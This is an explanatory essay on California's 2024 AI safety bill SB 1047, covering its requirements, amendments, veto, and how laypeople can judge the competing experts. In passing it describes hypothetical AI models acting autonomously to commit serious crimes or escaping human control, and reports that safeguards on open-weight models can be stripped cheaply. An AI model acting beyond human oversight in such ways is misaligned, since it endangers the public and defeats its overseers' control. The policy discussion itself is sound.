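# The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 and the credibility of AI safety experts

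## The bill, its path through the Legislature, and how to judge an expert

SB 1047, formally titled the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped someone build. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and a narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025.

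None of the harms in question had happened, and most of the models that might cause them did not exist yet. Legislators therefore had no accident record like those available for a drug or a type of aircraft. They had to rely on people who claimed to know the subject, and those people disagreed in public. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about whether the researchers who warned of disaster were competent and honest, who paid them, and whether the experts on the other side deserved any more trust.

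### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, could also produce a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the thresholds for operations but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. The bill therefore did not cover cheap models, however capable they were, and this later figured in Newsom's veto.

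The other definition, critical harm, covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the dangerous information elsewhere.

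Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The rest of the scheme depended on this protocol, which described the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the Attorney General the full one on request. No state office had to approve the protocol before work began.

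The bill's shutdown requirement, popularly called the "kill switch", covered training runs and copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, did not need to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Reasonable care is the ordinary legal standard of precaution. The bill listed some factors for judging it, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer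 had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

These duties also applied to some copies and modified versions of covered models, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor, in most cases, a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the June version had no minimum cost.

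Other obligations lasted as long as the model stayed in use. The bill required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance; an earlier draft had required that statement to be made under penalty of perjury. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, even if it hurt no one. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's parameters, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

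The bill protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on critical risks, and it applied even if the model in question was too small to be a covered model. The bill also required companies to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, and operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

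The bill relied on the Attorney General to enforce it through civil lawsuits. The main penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance.

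The bill would also create two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance. It would include an expert in AI safety, a member from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. A separate consortium would design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and others without large budgets. The CalCompute provisions would take effect only if a later state budget funded them.

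### From introduction to veto

Wiener first raised the idea in a placeholder bill in September 2023, and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote large parts of it, and explained why in *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for its hearing on 18 June. Among other changes, the committee made outside audits compulsory and limited the shutdown duty for modified copies to those the developer controlled.

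The best-known amendments date from 15 August, the day the bill cleared its last Assembly committee, though LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists printed versions under 19 and 22 August. Some of the changes answered requests from the AI company Anthropic. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a nonprofit newsroom's record of the bill, show the changes. The amendments removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its role of receiving reports to the Attorney General. They also removed the perjury clause. Earlier drafts had barred the release of a model that "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the new draft changed this to a model that "will" cause or materially enable one. "Reasonable assurance" became reasonable care. Some changes eased the demands on developers, but the amendments also brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to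 2026.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, although the amended text was mostly softer. Part of the increase in opposition reflects turnout, since 33 senators voted in May and 39 in August, but the number in favor also fell, from 32 to 30. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it twenty days later, and the Legislature did not override him.

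In California a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that back it and often help to draft it. SB 1047 had three:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that had organised a widely signed statement on extinction risk in 2023.
- Economic Security California Action cared most about market power, and objected that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models.
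- Encode Justice, a youth-led group, argued that the bill wrote into law what the leading companies already did.

Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had pressed for rules against price discrimination by cloud companies and model developers. Those rules were in the June text but not the final one.

The early organised opposition came from trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be held responsible for misuse they could neither foresee nor prevent. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest AI firms, although it liked the bill's CalCompute proposal. Over the summer, OpenAI, several well-known AI scientists and members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also came out against the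 bill.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined how laypeople, such as legislators or newspaper readers, can choose between experts who contradict each other. A scientist can judge another scientist by comparing the other's opinions with their own. Laypeople don't have opinions on the subject that are reliable enough for this, so they must look for evidence about the experts instead. Goldman listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each side presents, agreement from other experts, the appraisals and credentials that other experts have given them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

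An expert's arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because only another expert can check many of the premises. But a layperson can check some of them, and can also watch how each side handles the other's points. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more. The June committee analysis includes one objection that the committee rebutted and one that it accepted. Opponents feared that open-source developers would have to build a kill switch into models that other people download. The committee replied that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and anyone could check that reply against the bill's definition. The Chamber of Commerce had correctly identified a "catch-22" in an earlier draft. Developers had to decide before training whether a model was harmless enough for an exemption, but they could not test the model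 until they had trained it. The committee accepted the point and removed the exemption, which was not the remedy the Chamber wanted, because it put every covered model under the full rules.

Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Debates over legislation are also hard to judge because the text keeps changing. The committee's answer about the kill switch was true of a definition it was then rewriting, and the older wording had given people reason to worry. Anyone judging such an exchange has to know which version of the bill each speaker was working from.

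Counting heads looks simpler. The CalMatters record includes a Senate committee analysis from the spring of 2024 that lists 41 organisations in support and nine opposed. Goldman's reply to this sort of tally is a piece of probability. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose an expert X is four times as likely to assert H if it is true as if it is false. Hearing X assert it should multiply a listener's odds on H by four. (The figure is only an illustration.) When a second expert Y agrees, the odds go up by a further factor:

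P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y reached the view independently and is as reliable as X, the factor is again four, and the odds have risen sixteenfold in total. If Y follows X, and would do so just as readily when X is wrong, the top and bottom of the ratio are equal and the factor is one, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a hundred more people like Y. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the people who agree had some chance of catching the first person's mistake.

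Neither list in the Senate analysis passes that test easily. Supporters included Redwood Research, FAR AI, MIT AI Alignment and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, all from one research community whose members read and train one another. The opponents were trade associations with overlapping memberships. In June, the committee cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its signers. OpenAI later opposed the bill. Signing the one-sentence statement was evidence that the signer took the danger seriously, but rather weak evidence about any particular law.

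Goldman treats credentials as an indirect form of agreement, because a degree or prize shows that established people in a field once judged someone competent by the field's own standards. The committee's analysis relied on credentials when it noted that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed the 2023 statement, held the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Bengio and Hinton went on to support SB 1047, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the award with them, opposed it. Credentials can't help a layperson choose between experts who are equally decorated, though they may still help filter out people who know nothing about the subject. The award was also for work on neural networks, so it isn't evidence of expertise in bioweapons, liability law or the economics of startups, which were also part of the argument over SB 1047.

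An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. Such a difference can arise without anyone lying, because an interest can bias a sincere judgment. The plainest interests in the SB 1047 fight were commercial. The committee opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that those companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The trade associations spoke for firms that would bear the costs.

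A bias shared by a whole field is a harder case. Goldman describes a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to attract funding. Outsiders have great difficulty detecting this because everyone qualified to judge belongs to the community. Critics of the bill said much the same about AI safety research. Visible and hidden interests both deserve weight, and a layperson will tend to overrate whichever a newspaper has just exposed. An interest is a reason to discount someone's word, but it does not refute an argument that others can check.

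Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best source of evidence, though it is seldom available. Laypeople can use it because they can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Few people can calculate the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right in this way must know something about the subject, especially if the questions have many possible answers, since a lucky guess is then unlikely.

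In 2024 neither side had much of a track record on whether advanced AI models could cause critical harm. The June analysis put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could cause a critical harm, and allowed that models above the threshold might be completely harmless. People did make predictions in 2024, and by late 2026 many of them could be checked. Some are more useful than others for judging the people who made them. Encode Justice wrote that models above the threshold were expected soon, a claim that could later be proved wrong. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as saying it was no longer obvious that more capable systems would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. That claim was reasonable but very hard to prove wrong,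 so having made it is little evidence of good judgment.

Forecasts of what SB 1047 would have done to startups or open-source software cannot be checked, because Newsom vetoed the bill. Warnings about an improbable disaster cannot be checked either, since a few years without one do not show that the warning was wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that this approach can work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper, argues that judging the experts instead of the issue will not reliably give a layperson a better justified opinion. Goldman himself claimed only modest results. His criteria are perhaps most useful for ruling out bad reasons to trust or distrust someone, and the fight over SB 1047 produced many of them.

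Experts influence governments as groups as well as through their individual credibility. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to such networks when they are unsure what to do, and the networks gain influence because their members agree. Haas observed that when experts split into rival factions, officials tend to decide more on political merits than on technical ones. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research applied the idea narrowly to groups of scientists, though Haas had meant it to include other professions.

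Haas also offered a way to tell such a network from an interest group. The network's members would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, while an interest group would continue. He added that a consensus among experts could be wrong. In 2024 the AI field had no consensus on the danger, let alone on the bill. If Haas was right, Newsom could therefore decide largely on political grounds and cite respected scientists in support of either decision.

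## The claim that AI developers could go to prison, and other disputes about the text

Much of the loudest opposition to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that then had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies. The two firms and their allies said that the bill could send developers to prison, and that it would demand proof nobody could give, apply to startups, and end open-weight AI. Laypeople could check these claims against the bill if they had the right version. The Legislature printed new versions on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July, before the large amendments of August.

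Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set out the firm's case against the bill on 19 June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). Two days later a Politico newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), reported that Y Combinator had come out against the bill for the first time, in a letter that roughly 140 AI startups also signed. Scott Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He complained of "highly inflammatory distortions" and asked for detailed proposals to improve the bill, which he said neither firm had sent. Around the same time, he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

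### Perjury and prison

Y Combinator made the strongest version of the prison claim. Its letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz's introduction to the Midha interview was more careful. It warned that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the planned regulator, which was roughly right. Midha then made the claim less precise by objecting to "civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad".

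The bill did contain a perjury clause at the time. Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July, a company with a covered model had to send the state a certificate of compliance within 30 days of release, and another every year. A senior officer had to sign the annual certificate under penalty of perjury, so a deliberate lie in it would be a crime. The certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and the steps the signer had taken to verify compliance.

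California defines perjury narrowly. Under Penal Code section 118, a person commits it by willfully stating as true something material that they know to be false. A prosecutor would therefore have had to prove that the certificate contained a material false statement and that the officer knew it was false when signing. FindLaw gives the usual sentence as two, three or four years and lists honest belief as a defence.

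Suppose an officer certifies that the company tested a model and found that it gave no help with biological weapons, and a year later someone uses the model to build one. The officer did not commit perjury if they believed the tests. If they had seen tests showing the opposite, the officer committed perjury by signing, even if nobody ever misuses the model. Y Combinator's sentence left out that the crime requires a lie. Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and irresponsible, and he was right on the substance.

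Opponents could have made a better point about unqualified assurances. Under California's standard jury instructions, reproduced in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2006), an unqualified statement that something is true counts as a known falsehood if the person making it does not know whether it is true. An executive who signed a flat assurance about a model that nobody fully understood might have come close to this. The executive could have avoided the problem by qualifying the statement, which the bill allowed because it asked for an assessment of the risk and an account of how the signer had checked.

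In its August reply, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". The firm still maintained that officers could face prosecution for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with the need to prove a knowing falsehood. Its stronger argument was that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. This objection to the clause is sensible, but it does not show that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse.

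Other opponents retreated even less. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* imagined a criminal who attaches malicious code to an innocent email that an AI model wrote. The trade group suggested that the model's developer might then face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But attaching code to the email would not make any of the developer's sworn statements false, just as the robber's choice of car would not make any of Ford's false.

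According to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a fact-check by the think tank Brookings, the August amendments replaced the perjury clause with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents to the government. Brookings doubted that this made much practical difference, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and convictions are rarer still, but it acknowledged a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. When lawmakers wrote SB 53 the following year, they exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to a later California Assembly analysis, and a similar exemption in the 2024 bill might have ended the dispute that June.

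### What "reasonable assurance" asked for

Midha also said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazards listed in the bill, and called this an impossible standard. Allied groups made much the same claim in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, using the word "guarantee".

This had some basis until June. Earlier drafts exempted a developer from most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. That wording is strong, even with "reasonably", but it was a condition for the exemption. A developer who could not meet it could still train the model by following the safety rules.

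The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Midha's interview came out two weeks later. In it, he described the standard as proof of a negative. The newer wording was available to him by then, since he also discussed the $100 million cost floor, which was added in the same amendments.

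The bill's defenders were not always careful about versions either. *Lies and deception*, a newsletter article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote, accused Andreessen Horowitz of "outright lies" and correctly pointed out that the bill's text at the time contradicted Midha. But the article also says the bill had only ever asked for reasonable assurance, which the drafts before 5 June disprove.

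In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz stopped using the language of proof and complained that the bill was vague. The firm wrote, accurately, that the bill explained what reasonable assurance did not mean but never defined it. Courts would eventually have settled the meaning, but developers would have had to guess until then. A vague law is also more open to constitutional challenge when it carries criminal penalties, as the bill did at the time.

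The complaint was weaker when opponents applied it to the definition of artificial intelligence. Y Combinator thought courts could stretch the bill to cover Google's search algorithm or even "pedestrian software". The definition was broad, but a system also had to pass the thresholds for computing power and cost before any duty applied. Wiener added that the definition followed the ones in President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act.

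In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill. The old standard concerned the result, requiring a developer's protocol to give grounds for confidence that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care concerns conduct, so a developer who took proper precautions can meet it even if something goes wrong. Brookings judged that the old standard had probably demanded more of developers, but that the new one had hundreds of years of precedent behind it. The change therefore likely made the bill less rigorous about safety but its legal requirements more certain. Brookings also thought that the misreading of "reasonable assurance" had contributed to the phrase's removal.

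### Whether startups would fall under the bill

Midha argued that as computing got cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a threshold that covered only the largest companies would later cover startups too. This was a good argument against the May text, which also covered any model that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model, however little computing it used. The 5 June text deleted that clause and added the $100 million floor, so the bill no longer covered a startup that matched a large company's model at a tenth of the cost.

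Midha replied that nobody knew which costs counted towards the $100 million, and asked whether they included researchers' salaries or the purchase of data. The bill defined the figure as the market price of the cloud computing used in training. His interviewer said that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. This confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. According to Andreessen Horowitz's own letter, an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

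The evidence in the August letter was similarly weak. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. Those fundraising totals didn't show how much the startups had spent on computing for any one model. The firm also counted three existing models above the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26, and Wiener wrote in his letter that no publicly released model had reached it.

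The same letter was right that the bill had a gap. Wiener had written that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", but the July text also covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. From 2027, the planned regulator could also have changed that threshold. A startup could therefore have come under the bill if computing prices fell or the regulator lowered the threshold. The August amendments closed the gap by setting a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million.

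Three hypothetical developers illustrate the thresholds in the final text. In these examples, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the developers spend all their money on computing, and both fine-tuners start from an open-weight model that the bill already covers.

| Spending | Operations this buys | Position under the final text |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million on fine-tuning | 5 × 10^24 | Outside the bill, with no duties |
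| $15 million on fine-tuning | 1.5 × 10^25 | Too few operations, so no duties of its own |
| $150 million on training | 1.5 × 10^26 | Covered, with the full set of duties |

The $10 million floor exempts the developer who spends $5 million, however cheap computing becomes. The July text had no floor, so it would have covered this developer once computing prices fell to a sixth of the assumed level.

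The developer who spends $15 million on fine-tuning is not covered as a fine-tuner. The final text required at least 3 × 10^25 operations as well as the $10 million in spending, and $15 million buys half that many operations. Brookings, like many people who summarised the bill, gave only the $10 million figure, which suggests that this developer is covered. The fine-tuned copy is a "derivative" of the original model, and the company that trained the original has to take reasonable care, before releasing that model, about what such copies might do. Lawmakers presumably meant this to apply to the $5 million copy too, but the drafting slip over cheap copies left that unclear. If the price of computing halved, $15 million would reach the threshold, and the fine-tuner would have to write its own safety protocol, test the model, hire an auditor and report incidents.

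A developer that spends $150 million has all those duties, and the first of them apply before training begins. The bill could therefore cover a very well-funded startup, even one that is two years old and has thirty employees. Most of the companies that signed Y Combinator's letter were far from spending that much.

Wiener overstated how limited the bill's liability was. In his letter to the two firms, he said the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The versions of the bill before and after his letter both allowed a civil penalty for a breach that had hurt nobody. Only the more drastic remedies, such as an order to shut a model down, required harm or an imminent threat. His description became much more accurate in August, when changes requested by Anthropic limited the penalties.

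His claim that people could already sue the maker of a harmful model for negligence was stronger. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between software companies and their users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That answer has little relevance to critical harms, because the victims would mostly be people who had signed no contract and had suffered death, injury or property damage.

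The two sides also argued about whether a company could avoid the bill by leaving California. Y Combinator said that companies outside the state would be free of the bill's burden, while Wiener said that the bill covered any developer doing business there. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such rule, and that courts presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. The bill's definition of a developer did not mention California, so each side assumed the answer it preferred. The firm also made a broader constitutional objection that the bill would burden trade between states far more than it benefited Californians. Judges would have had to decide both questions if the bill had not been vetoed.

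### Open-weight models

The week Wiener introduced the bill, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Much of this fear came from the shutdown requirement, since requiring companies to be able to switch off downloaded copies would in effect forbid them to publish a model's weights.

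The 5 June text limited the shutdown duty to computers owned or controlled by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a standard licence without negotiation, which describes most open-weight licences. A rewrite on 20 June required developers to be able to shut down all derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" with no mention of control. Wiener told the investors that the recent amendment made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the words did not say so, and the firm had a point. However, unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which favoured Wiener's reading. Brookings, though generally hard on the bill's opponents, called the matter ambiguous. The final text added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered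 model".

Andreessen Horowitz was less convincing when it compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. A company can shut down the copies of a model on its own servers without adding special code to the model.

Liability for what other people do to a model was a harder problem, and the amendments never fully solved it. Brookings notes that under the 16 May version, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. Later drafts transferred responsibility after enough fine-tuning. Critics also worried about liability when someone used a harmless output to cause harm. One of them, in the newsletter From the New World, described an AI-written email that a criminal sends with a link to malware. The 3 July text excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

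The developer's duty of care still extended to altered copies. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Law professor Mark Lemley, interviewed for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, said that companies releasing open-source code could not possibly track the changes other people made to it. Like the venture firms, Mozilla (2024) was worried, and in joint comments on the bill with EleutherAI and Hugging Face it warned of serious harm to open-source development. Ben Brooks (2024) argued in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might suppress open releases as a side effect. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes image-generating models.

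Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, took this argument furthest. He held that if developers were liable for other people's misuse, they would stop releasing open models, which would end the research and businesses built on them. Lawrence Lessig (2024), a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* that the shutdown requirement would instead make open models more attractive to build on. He compared it to the circuit breakers in an electrical grid, which do not discourage anyone from selling electrical goods. He reasoned that a company can itself be sued if it builds a product on an unreasonably dangerous model, so it would benefit from a way to stop runaway harm.

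Lessig's argument has a gap, because he also reassured readers that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. An open-weight model on a startup's own servers is not under the developer's control, so the bill would not have given that startup a circuit breaker. He can still argue that requiring developers to test and secure a model before release would make it safer to build on. That is plausible, but the benefit is smaller than the one he described.

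LeCun's argument assumed much wider liability than the bill would have created. A developer would have been liable for misuse only if it had also failed to take reasonable care, and the bill addressed only critical harms. If a model could not contribute to such a harm, its developer would mostly have had to do testing and paperwork, although cautious lawyers might still have advised some companies against release.

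His prediction looks much better for a model that could cause critical harm. If only its safeguards prevented such harm and anyone could remove them for a few dollars, a developer would have struggled to argue that publishing the weights was reasonable. The bill would probably have stopped that release, as its supporters intended. Opponents could have openly objected to this on policy grounds without claiming that the bill banned open models in general.

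## The use of "doomer" against the bill's supporters

Readers could settle much of the argument over perjury, startups and open models by reading the bill. Opponents also attacked its supporters as "doomers", a dismissive word for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe. They used the word, along with "science fiction" and similar phrases, to suggest that SB 1047 rested on a belief no sensible legislator should share.

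### How opponents used the word

An early example came in May 2024 from Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI. After listening to Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, for several hours, Jeffries called him charming, measured and "incredibly dangerous" in a post on X that Weekly Digest reproduced. He accused Hendrycks of lying about how the bill treated open-source AI. He also put Hendrycks's "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, at 80 percent.

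Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, took a similar line that summer. Replying to a posted list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much AI safety research, he wrote, "EA just doing EA things". Sharon Goldman (2024) reported the remark on 15 July in Fortune's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. She wrote that the issues were more serious than a clash between "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, though the fight might look like one at first. By 11 August Wiener had complained to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who opposed the bill, that certain opponents regularly dismissed its supporters as doomers with fears out of the *Terminator* films (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024).

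*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a newsletter article published by From the New World after the August amendments, made the attack most plainly. It quoted Lofgren's objections that the bill had little evidence behind it, would hurt open-source development, used arbitrary thresholds, and dealt with catastrophic risks that were the federal government's responsibility. It then said outright what it claimed Lofgren had only implied, that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. But Lofgren's four objections were about the bill, not anyone's beliefs or money, and supporters could answer them.

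The same article argued that doomers played dirty tricks either because they thought the end was near and had no long-term reputation to protect, or because they could see opinion turning against them. As an example of dishonesty, the author cited the Center for AI Safety's announcement that the amendments had eliminated the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The author said lawmakers had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models, but the June draft already contained both bodies, with the division working under the board. The announcement was broadly accurate, although other offices inherited some of the division's work.

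Brian Chau, executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, wrote a Reason magazine article headlined *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Yann LeCun joined the criticism in September, after more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had urged Newsom to sign the bill. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that he blamed many supporters' "distorted view" on inexperience and on naivety about how difficult the next steps in AI would be. After the veto, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped lead the opposition, wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that some people used "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence" to advance their agendas. LeCun at least gave a reason why the supporters would prove wrong, which later progress in AI could test.

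Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who backed the bill, used similar language about its critics, predicting in The Nation (2024) that the stifling of progress they "doomsay about" would never happen.

### The argument inside the insult

The argument behind the word "doomer" is roughly that the people who wrote SB 1047 believe AI may wipe out humanity, that nobody has shown they are right, and that legislators should therefore reject a law that makes sense only if they are.

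Many opponents made parts of this case politely. Mark Lemley told Stanford Law School that he thought the risk of "rogue AI" was "significantly overstated". Ng told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks of the technology when it should address concrete risks of actual applications, and he developed the point in *The Problem With California's SB 1047*, published in TIME on 29 August 2024. In its August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz called his intentions laudable and argued about the bill's effects. In *Open Letter*, which had 228 signatories, Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that AI regulation should be "grounded in evidence".

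The premise that supporters believed AI could cause human extinction was accurate for at least one sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement had put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kokotajlo also believed that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). It is also fair to call the belief unproven, since the statement was one sentence and a list of names.

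But people on both sides of the fight over the bill held this belief. Besides Sam Altman, the statement's signers included his OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Google, like OpenAI, went on to oppose SB 1047. If signing made someone a doomer, the label also applied to people who ran some of the companies that the bill's opponents were defending.

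Opponents could cite some good evidence for the claim that the law made sense only if extinction was a real danger. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It also called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase it took from an open letter by AI company employees. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, summarised the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". The shutdown requirement and the provision on crimes that a model commits by itself also reflect a worry about losing control.

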